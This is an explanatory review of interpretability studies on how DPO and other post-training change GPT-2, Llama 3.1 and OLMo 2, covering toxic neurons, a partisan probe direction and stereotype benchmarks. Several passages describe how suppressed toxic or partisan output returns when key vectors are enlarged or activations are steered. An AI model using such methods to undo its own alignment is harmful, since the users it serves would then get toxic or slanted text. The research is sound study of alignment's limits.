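In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, with DPO alone, using the original model as the reference policy. They then examined the weights and activations, and concluded that DPO left the model's ability to write toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. Toxic language isn't a social group, but this is a cleaner test than the comparison of Llama 3 with its Instruct version, which covered a whole post-training recipe.

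### Neurons that promote toxic words

As a language model reads, each layer adds something to the activations it received from the layer before. Much of this comes from neurons, and GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of them in each of its 24 layers. If the incoming activations are $x$, the neurons in one layer add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, because its dot product with $x$ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the value vector $v_i$ the neuron adds. Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely.

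To find the value vectors that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It classified 94% of new comments correctly. They then looked for the value vectors closest in direction to the probe, and many of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the final layer's activations while the model generated text reduced its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector's direction influences the output.

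For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair without steering, and the rejected one while the researchers steered it towards toxicity. They set beta to 0.1 and tested the models on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
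| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors enlarged | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO cut toxicity by more than half but barely changed the model's weights. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before training (1 means the same direction). The average difference was below 0.00001, although a similarity of 0.99 alone would allow a vector to change by about 14% of its length.

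### How small shifts add up

After DPO, the toxic neurons were less active, although their own weights had barely changed. The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for one toxic neuron in a late layer.

| Step | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers produce the activations $x$ | $k \cdot x = 2$ | 2,000 neurons each lower $k \cdot x$ by 0.0015, so it is −1 |
| The toxic neuron responds | Its activation is about 1.95 | Its activation is about −0.16 |
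| It adds its value vector | Swear words become much more likely | Swear words become slightly less likely |

Lee and colleagues found that DPO shifted the activations entering layer 19 of GPT-2 in a consistent direction, away from the region that triggers one of the most toxic neurons. That neuron's key and value vectors did not change. The shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, where no single neuron changed much.

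Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift they helped cause, because most neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations at any given moment. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training moves its value vector by 0.01 towards the toxic region, the neuron's contribution moves by 0.001 away from it. Someone who examined only the weights could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

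To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of them by ten, so that the neurons would respond much more strongly to any activations that still matched. Toxicity returned to its original level and perplexity didn't rise. This is good evidence that the toxic value vectors were still usable. Making the same change to the original GPT-2 as a control would make the evidence more convincing, because enlarging those keys might make any version of the model more toxic.

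The training data may also have favoured this result. The researchers used their toxicity probe to steer GPT-2 when generating the rejected continuations, so DPO penalised text produced with the same direction they later studied, which human comparisons would target less precisely.

### The reanalysis in four models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues found the first explanation incomplete. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, with the same pairs of continuations and the same beta. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, was also a co-author.

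The researchers used a form of activation patching, in which they set the activations of chosen neurons in each original model to their average values after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of the fall in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma.

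The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. The cosine similarity between old and new value vectors was again about 0.99, but the average shift in activations ranged from 0.7% in Llama to 17% in Mistral. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, based on whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from the toxic direction and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. The last two columns give each group's share of these neurons in two of the models.

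| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 7% | 25% |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls | 39% | 24% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3% | 25% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises | 51% | 26% |

In Gemma and Mistral, each group made up 20% to 30%. The researchers then patched the groups one after another. The next table shows how much of DPO's toxicity reduction they had reproduced at each stage, calculated from their published scores.

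| Neurons patched so far | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Anti-toxic, negative added | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Toxic, negative added | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Anti-toxic, positive added | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

These figures depend on the order of patching, so the increase from one row to the next doesn't measure a group's separate contribution. The effects also aren't additive. In Mistral, patching the 256 most toxic neurons had a larger effect than patching the whole first group of about 70,000.

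Patching can reproduce more than 100% of DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in all four models.

Even random shifts would put some neurons in each of the four groups, because the groups cover every way in which a neuron's contribution to toxicity can fall. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random, since their size did not correlate with how closely a neuron's value vector matched the toxic direction. The grouping also relies on measuring toxicity along a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another, so the groups no longer made sense.

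In a second intervention, the researchers chose neurons by how closely they aligned with the probe, rather than by how DPO had changed them. They took the most closely aligned 55% and changed each one's activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models without changing any weights, though the text overlapped less with real Wikipedia articles than before. Tiny shifts across a network can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, which makes the distributed explanation plausible.

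### Bypassing a capacity and removing it

A network keeps its capacity for a behaviour if some prompt or intervention can still produce it. Its tendency is how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use. DPO greatly reduced GPT-2's tendency to write toxic text, but enlarging the key vectors brought the swear words back, which suggests that the capacity survived. If training had removed the capacity, for instance by rewriting the toxic value vectors, enlarging the keys would not have had this effect.

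Yang and colleagues describe harmful capacities after DPO as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the network could release them. Their interventions don't test this, because they made the original models less toxic. The GPT-2 experiment was the only attempt to make a DPO model toxic again.

The strong, style-only claim about social groups predicts that components learned in pretraining survive almost unchanged, and they did. It also predicts that activations stay the same until the last steps before the output, but in GPT-2 they had already shifted by layer 12 of 24. Because nearly identical weights produced different activations, a researcher can't infer from small weight changes that a model's representations are intact.

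Neither study settles whether the trained models still recognised toxic text as well as before, which would take new probes to test. How far the result extends to stereotypes is also uncertain, although other researchers have made a similar argument about partisanship. There are few swear words, and a single value vector can promote many of them. Linking Muslims with violence requires a connection between a group and a trait, both of which appear in many legitimate contexts. Every training pair in these experiments also penalised toxicity, whereas ordinary preference data rarely contrast a stereotyped answer with a neutral one.

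### Small weight changes without a KL penalty

Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and widely spread because the KL penalty discourages each weight from moving far. Yang and colleagues also think this is likely, and they tuned an additional KL coefficient for each model to preserve its fluency. Neither study reports a run without the penalty. The KL term measures change in the model's output probabilities rather than its weights, so its effect on the weights needs a direct test.

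In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed by more than 0.00001. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like RLOO, scores each answer against others to the same prompt. In that test, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. Training with SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference policy, also left most weights unchanged.

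Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training on text that the model would already be likely to write. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, offer a simpler explanation: the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, the median learning rate was ten times higher for SFT than for the other methods. Piskorz and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones and varied the learning rate separately from the source of the text. At the lower rate, 85% to 90% of weights moved by less than a millionth, compared with 52% to 60% at a rate five times higher. Whether the text came from the small model or the large one made little difference.

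Rounding hides many of the remaining changes. Developers often run models in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.05 has to change by about 0.0002 before its bfloat16 value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes roughly 65 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, set the KL penalty to zero and found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step, even though training computed updates for nearly all of them. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that rounding also suppresses updates in DPO.

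Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding exaggerates the pattern but don't think it is the whole cause. Different training runs from the same model tended to change the same weights, and this overlap disappeared when they scrambled a layer's structure without altering what it computed. They argue that the pretrained network itself steers updates away from its most influential weights. They also point out that PPO-style limits on each update keep the model's outputs from changing much in one step, even with no KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a related tendency over whole runs. Among the possible solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to reach those with a small KL divergence from the starting model.

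Most of this evidence comes from training on mathematics and similar tasks. It shows that weights can stay almost unchanged without a KL penalty, so the penalty is a doubtful explanation for how little GPT-2's weights moved. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and stopped after about 6,000 pairs, or 1,500 updates, so the weights had little chance to move with or without a penalty. Training GPT-2 with SimPO on the same toxic pairs, at the same learning rate, would show whether the bypass also forms without a reference policy.

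## A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that alignment leaves the model's partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes. Lee and colleagues made a similar claim about toxicity. Tam's comparison covers Meta's whole post-training recipe, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO or its KL penalty.

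### Reading a politician's party from activations

The probe came from Tam's earlier work on the aligned model alone, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a linear classifier on the activations at each of its 32 layers to predict the author's party. The classifiers at the first few layers did little better than chance, but those from layer 14 onwards did well. Tam chose layer 18 for further study because it left enough later layers for an intervention to take effect.

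At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.935 on tweets it had not been trained on. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so random guessing would give 0.5. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the activations probably contain more information about party than the model's answers show.

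The probe gives each text a score

$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at layer 18 and $\omega$ is the direction the classifier learned. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic ones −0.086. Some of that difference may reflect individual politicians' habits instead of party, unless the test tweets came from politicians who were absent from the training data.

### The same prompts before and after alignment

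To compare the two models, Tam gave both 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and scored their activations with the same probe.

| Score | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model's texts also took a side, though not always the same one. For example, it wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model instead described the policy or listed arguments for and against it.

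The scores in the table are weak evidence that partisanship shrinks towards the centre. Tam trained the probe only on the aligned model and acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores can't be interpreted as partisan. The base model's highest score, for a prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation, is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, far outside the range of the probe's training data. That prompt accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance, but without it the spread would still be nearly three times the Instruct model's.

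The Instruct model's average score is higher than that of Republican tweets, even though the text is balanced. Tam attributes most of this offset to the average position of congressional tweets along the probe's direction, and some of it to a preference for formal, structured writing. So neither model's score measures how partisan a prompt or its answer is.

### Sparse autoencoders and the silent features

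Single neurons are hard to interpret because, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts and one concept is often spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to untangle them. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

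Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. For any given text, most of the $z_i$ are zero. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to identify what they have in common.

Tam's autoencoder learned 32,768 features from the aligned model's activations on the tweets, 64 of which could be active at a time. Among the features that best predicted party, Tam found five with recognisable political content. They responded to progressive legislation, Republican opposition messages, crime and inflation, social justice advocacy, and attacks on the Biden administration. On the 84 prompts, none of the five activated in the Instruct model.

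That change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the study reports only seven activations in the base model, out of a possible 420. The anti-Biden feature responded to the Heritage Foundation prompt, and the social justice feature responded to six prompts, three of them about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. None of the five features was reported as active when the base model attacked Medicare for All or criticised Donald Trump's presidency, so their inactivity in the Instruct model can't explain why it writes more neutrally. Alignment also didn't switch these features off in general, since Tam identified them from tweets that activate them in the aligned model.

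Across all 84 prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the Instruct model used 244. On an average prompt, about 18 of the 64 active features (28.3%) were the same in both models. One feature, which responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language, contributed most to the Instruct model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts. If these differences are real, post-training changed how the model encodes political prompts by layer 18 of 32. That would count against the strong style-only claim, even though part of the change is about style.

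The overlap figure may be misleading for two reasons. The autoencoder was trained on the aligned model's activations, so it may describe the base model's activations badly. Two models can also appear to use different features for the same concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes this problem even in a method that fits one set of features to both models. A shared concept can look as if it exists only in the chat model because the base model encodes it with a different combination of features.

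The format of the prompts may matter more. Chat models normally receive a message wrapped in special markers, the last of which opens the model's reply. In *The Neutral Mask*, most of the published Instruct answers start a new sentence, as a reply would, while in Tam's earlier study the same model carried on from the middle of the prompt. That difference would make sense if only the later study used the markers. If it also took the activations from the last token, as the earlier one did, then every Instruct score would come from the same marker. The scores would then cluster, the model would reuse the same few features, and the overlap with the base model would be low, even if the way the model encodes abortion or Medicare had not changed. Running both models on exactly the same text would settle whether the format explains these results.

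### The same push in both models

To test for causal effects, Tam added feature directions to the activations at layer 18 as the models generated text. Tam tested two policy features, three style features and the full probe direction on 12 prompts, at five strengths including zero. The table summarises the published examples for two prompts, with the strongest push towards each feature.

| Prompt | Push | Base model's text | Instruct model's text |
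|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity programmes in government are | None | A good idea and the law | Description of their purpose |
| | Anti-Biden | A joke, and only about race | Description of their purpose |
| | Progressive | A moral imperative | Description, with a mention of historical barriers |
| Abortion access should be | None | A right, not a privilege | Arguments on each side |
| | Progressive | A right, limited by a ban on federal funding | A complex issue with various perspectives |

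Only the anti-Biden push reversed the base model's position, turning support for diversity programmes into ridicule. Both progressive pushes moved the text further in the direction it already leaned. The Instruct model stayed balanced, apart from a slight change of emphasis. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it rests on selected examples, and a blind rating of all 720 texts would be more convincing.

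Tam concludes that alignment "severs" the causal path from partisan representations to text. On this view, the Instruct model is functionally neutral, meaning its output is balanced in ordinary use, but not structurally neutral, because the partisan structure still exists inside it. Tam considers functional neutrality fragile because anything that reconnects this structure to the output could bring the partisan text back.

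Part of the argument for this conclusion is arithmetic. Tam observes that a push shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and infers that the aligned model's representations still respond while its text does not. But if $\alpha$ is the strength of the push and $\hat d$ is the feature's direction, the shift is

$$(h + \alpha \hat d)\cdot\omega - h\cdot\omega = \alpha\,\hat d\cdot\omega$$

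The activations $h$ cancel out, so the anti-Biden feature at full strength raises the score by 1.46 in both models, and would do the same in a network with random weights. Tam points out that the shifts depend only on this dot product, but later mistakenly treats them as evidence about the aligned model.

The same problem affects the claim that the five features and the rest of the dictionary remain after alignment. Those directions belong to the autoencoder, and changing the language model doesn't change them. They would remain even if post-training had removed all political information from the language model.

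### Disconnected or outweighed

The evidence supports a narrower result. The aligned model still encodes a politician's party when it reads their tweet, and some interventions that change the base model's text have little effect on the aligned model's text. This doesn't mean that alignment has removed the link between the encoding and what the model writes.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin a partisan answer or a neutral one, while the aligned model begins a partisan answer 1% of the time. A push that adds 2 to the log-odds of the partisan answer raises its probability from 50% to 88% in the base model and from 1% to 7% in the aligned one. Someone who read only the most probable answers would see a reversal in the base model and no change in the aligned one, although the push had the same effect on the log-odds in both. A push of 6 would raise the aligned model's probability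 to about 80%. Preference training that rewards neutral answers could produce this pattern just by changing the starting odds, as in the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective.

Tam's earlier experiments fit this explanation better than they fit a severed connection. Tam pushed the Instruct model's activations along the full probe direction on 150 prompts, using pushes 15% to 30% as large as the activations, and these did make the model partisan. When pushed to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be fairer and more effective. When pushed to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and made up a quotation from a Republican congressman. The results were uneven. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, for instance, and neither affected advice on which car to buy.

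If the path had really been severed at layer 18, steering at that layer could not have worked through it. The later paper cites these experiments as proof that the neutrality is fragile. They do support that, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that the path was severed. *The Neutral Mask* also included the full direction in its own steering test, but reports only how the direction affected the scores, not the text. Comparing the direction's effect on the two models' texts would have been more informative than comparing individual features.

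Other aligned models can also be steered through their internal activations. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the ideology that instruction-tuned models expressed by changing the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. The choice of feature may matter too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes features that mainly analyse the input from those that mainly affect the output, and Tam chose features by how well they identified the party behind a tweet. That could explain why such features steer a model weakly, but not why they steered the base model and not the aligned one.

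### Directions fitted to both models

The steering test gives some evidence that the base and aligned models share structure, because directions learned from the aligned model changed the base model's text in the expected way. A study of the same two models makes the strength of this evidence clearer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted directions separately in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then swapped them between the models.

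Replacing the Instruct model's truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones, with the base model's made little difference. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model correctly classified 95.9% of the Instruct model's activations, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. The two directions were also about equally effective at flipping the Instruct model's answers between true and false.

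Refusal was different. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut it to 95%. The refusal direction transferred only from the Instruct model to the base model.

Tam tested only whether the partisan direction transfers from the aligned model to the base model. That kind of transfer succeeds even for refusal, whose representation post-training changed, so the partisan direction could resemble either truthfulness or refusal. A researcher could find out which by training a party probe on the base model, measuring how well it classifies the aligned model's activations, and steering the aligned model along the base model's direction. The tweets are already available, and both models could process them in the same format.

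No published study seems to have compared a model's partisan direction before and after post-training. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found directions in three chat models that predict how liberal or conservative a lawmaker is, but it didn't test any base models. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) fitted ideological directions in a DeepSeek chat model and a Mistral base model. Because these models come from different families, the differences between them can't be attributed to post-training.

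### Political answers in other pairs of models

More researchers have compared the answers of base and aligned models. Many find that aligned models lean left, whereas Tam's aligned model seemed neutral. Tam suggests that the lean may be an artefact of forced-choice questionnaires, since a model that must agree or disagree can't explain that there are arguments on both sides.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their own stance on posts by politicians from around the world. Their multiple-choice questions included "neutral" and "not sure" as answers, so the study offers a partial check.

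| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Post-training made all three models more neutral, as Tam would expect. But the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied, still chose something other than "neutral" almost nine times out of ten. Its balanced style in open-ended writing evidently doesn't carry over to every format where it could stay neutral.

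Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They found that many models that appeared moderate on average were very liberal on some topics and very conservative on others.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and aligned models on a political questionnaire and found no consistent change in bias. After instruction tuning, the political bias score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 12.8 to 28.7, but the standard errors were so large that the rise could be due to chance. The score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed, from 9.2 to 9.4.

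Some political leanings originate before post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions in training documents with those of three families of open models on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. In the data for OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in pretraining, 6.3 to 1 in SFT and 4.5 to 1 in DPO, although only about 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned either way. Eight issues are too few to show that the data caused the positions, but the results are evidence against the idea that alignment alone creates a model's politics.

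### From party to race and gender

Party is a convenient test case because politicians state their party, so their tweets provide a large amount of labelled text. Race and gender are harder to study this way, and the results for party may not carry over to them.

Tam's probe detects who wrote a text. It is most like a probe that detects whether a writer uses African American English. Both would show only that the model recognises a group, not what it associates with the group's members. The study didn't test for partisan stereotypes, such as the belief that Republicans are uneducated or that Democrats are unpatriotic.

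The desired answers also differ. Developers want a model to give both sides of a dispute about health care, and a model can learn that as a general format for contested questions. But training has to make the model reject the claim that Muslims are violent rather than present the case for and against it. The habit of listing perspectives that keeps Llama 3.1 neutral about Medicare therefore gives little protection against racial or religious stereotypes, and might even make them seem more respectable.

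The parallel is closer where a bias is covert. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares slanted framing in political answers to the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, because both biases show in how a model treats people rather than in the opinions it states. Tam has a similar worry, that a model could infer a user's party during a conversation and adjust its answers. Neither of Tam's studies tested this with users who revealed their politics. Changing the activations directly is a poor substitute, since ordinary conversation may never move them as far.

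Even results for race and gender can't be substituted for each other. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that after DPO, the small model OLMo 2 1B scored slightly higher on gender stereotypes and slightly lower on racial ones. To find out whether post-training disconnected a racial stereotype, a researcher will have to fit directions for that group and that trait in both the base model and the aligned one.

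## Stereotypes traced from pretraining to the finished model

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, which covers gender, race and occupation, Omar Yahia, Xuran Zhou and colleagues compared the internals of base models with those of their aligned versions. They also followed stereotype scores through more than 780 checkpoints, from the first steps of pretraining to the finished model. They conclude that models pick up stereotypes very early and that post-training mostly leaves them in place.

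### Two sets of sentences

The scores come from CrowS-Pairs, which OpenAI used to test InstructGPT, and StereoSet, which other researchers used to test reward models. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same claim about young people. Yahia and colleagues used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs.

The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable:

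$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\log P(x_i^{s})}{b(x_i^{s})} > \frac{\log P(x_i^{a})}{b(x_i^{a})}\right]$$

Here $x_i^{s}$ and $x_i^{a}$ are the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences of pair $i$, $b$ is a sentence's length in bytes, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model with no overall preference should score 50%.

Changes in a CrowS-Pairs score are more informative than its level, because 50% is not a reliable neutral point. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 46% overall and 21% on the religion pairs. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so it presumably favours whichever sentence has more bytes per token. By the end of pretraining, the model chose the stereotyped sentence in 43% of religion pairs, twice as often as at the start, even though that score alone would suggest a slight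 preference against religious stereotypes.

### The first few percent of pretraining

The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 1B for about 1.9 million steps and published checkpoints along the way. Yahia and colleagues found that bias rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. Nearly two thirds of the total increase came in the first 10,000 steps, about half a percent of pretraining, when the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 54.9%.

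The model was also learning to predict ordinary text over this period, and the researchers suspect that both gains come from learning which words occur together. To check, they counted words in a sample of the pretraining data. If *Italy* appears near *lazy* more often than near *diligent*, allowing for how common each word is, the data favour the stereotype of lazy Italians. From about step 2,000, models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the data favoured it, and this relation lasted through post-training. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) also traced bias to pretraining data and found that models amplify the imbalances there. Both results fit Resnik's argument that a model has no basis for separating prejudice from other patterns in its text.

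Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their own experiments show how hard that could be. They compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of data, and all scored above 50% on both benchmarks. Keeping only the top-rated tenth of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. The study didn't test any post-training designed to reduce stereotypes, so it can't show that such training would fail.

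### Scores after each stage of post-training

OLMo 2 1B went through SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The table shows its CrowS-Pairs scores at the end of each stage, starting with mid-training, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training.

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race | Nationality | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
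| SFT | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 59.6% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% | 40.9% |
| Finished model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The finished model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 1,001 of the 1,677 pairs, one fewer than before post-training. The total barely changed partly because the scores for gender and nationality rose while those for race and sexual orientation fell. Most of these shifts happened during SFT. They may be mostly noise, because the race score also moved by almost four points between two neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining, and only 93 pairs are about sexual orientation.

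SFT has no KL penalty, yet the overall score changed about as little during SFT as during DPO, so the penalty isn't needed to explain why the score barely changed. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained little that would change the model's preferences between such sentences.

Stability on this test also doesn't guarantee stability on others. Li and colleagues asked their models direct questions, counted "Yes" answers as agreement with stereotypes, and found that agreement more than doubled after SFT and preference training.

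### Corrupting the group word

The bias score shows how often a model prefers the stereotype, but not by how much or which activations are responsible. To study those questions, Yahia and colleagues used causal tracing on StereoSet's sentences about gender, race and profession. Like the researchers who located dialect information in a model's layers, they added noise to the important words and then restored saved activations. They measured the strength of a preference as

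$$\mathrm{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log P(x_i^{s}) - \log P(x_i^{a})\big]$$

where each log-probability is an average per token. They recorded this preference in three runs. For "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with *diligent*, the clean run uses the normal input, the corrupted run adds noise to *Italy*, and the restored run keeps the noise but puts back the clean activation for one token at one layer.

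The share of the lost preference that returns is the normalised indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means restoring the single activation brought back the whole preference, and 0 means it brought back none. For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 with noise. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer raised it to about 0.212, an effect of 0.70.

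In that example, 60% of the preference remained after noise was added. Across the three base models that have aligned versions, corrupting the group word removed between 40% and 85% of the preference, depending on the model and the type of stereotype. Some of what remained may reflect group information that the noise didn't remove, but part of it probably has nothing to do with groups. A model may assign *lazy* a higher probability than *diligent*, whatever the country.

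Post-training barely changed which activations mattered. In OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the effect at each layer differed by no more than 0.17 before and after post-training. The strength of the preferences changed modestly. The table gives the change from the base model to the aligned model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
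| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% (1.3 to 15.6) | −2.6% (−14.0 to 7.4) | +14.1% (3.1 to 26.8) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% (−0.6 to 5.0) | −4.0% (−9.1 to 0.4) | +9.7% (5.6 to 14.4) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% (−7.9 to 7.1) | −1.8% (−13.6 to 11.3) | −8.9% (−19.6 to 2.1) |

Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, and all three show increases. So there is no clear evidence that post-training weakened any of these stereotypes, even the racial ones, whose three estimates are slightly negative.

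The increases may not be changes in stereotyping either. In OLMo 2, the preference on the profession sentences grew by 0.028, but the part that disappeared when the researchers corrupted the group word grew by only 0.004. Most of the increase could therefore be a change in the probability the model assigns to the trait words in general. In Llama 3.2, most of the decrease depended on the group word, although these differences are small and uncertain.

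### Swapping activations between the two models

Yahia and colleagues then corrupted the group word in the aligned model and inserted the activation that the base model had produced for the same word at the same layer. They also did the reverse. If post-training had changed how the model encodes the group, the other model's activations should have worked less well than each model's own.

Borrowed activations worked about as well as the model's own. At the first layer, their effects on the group word differed by at most 0.024, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The researchers report similar results for the other layers and for two other positions in the sentence. This is some of the most direct evidence that a representation of a stereotype can survive post-training.

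The published first-layer figures are the weakest part of that evidence. Restoring the first layer's output at the corrupted word mostly restores the word's identity, which any two models with similar early layers should encode similarly. These models had similar weights throughout, with a median cosine similarity between 0.987 and 0.9999. The later layers are a harder test because the network could have connected the group with a trait by then.

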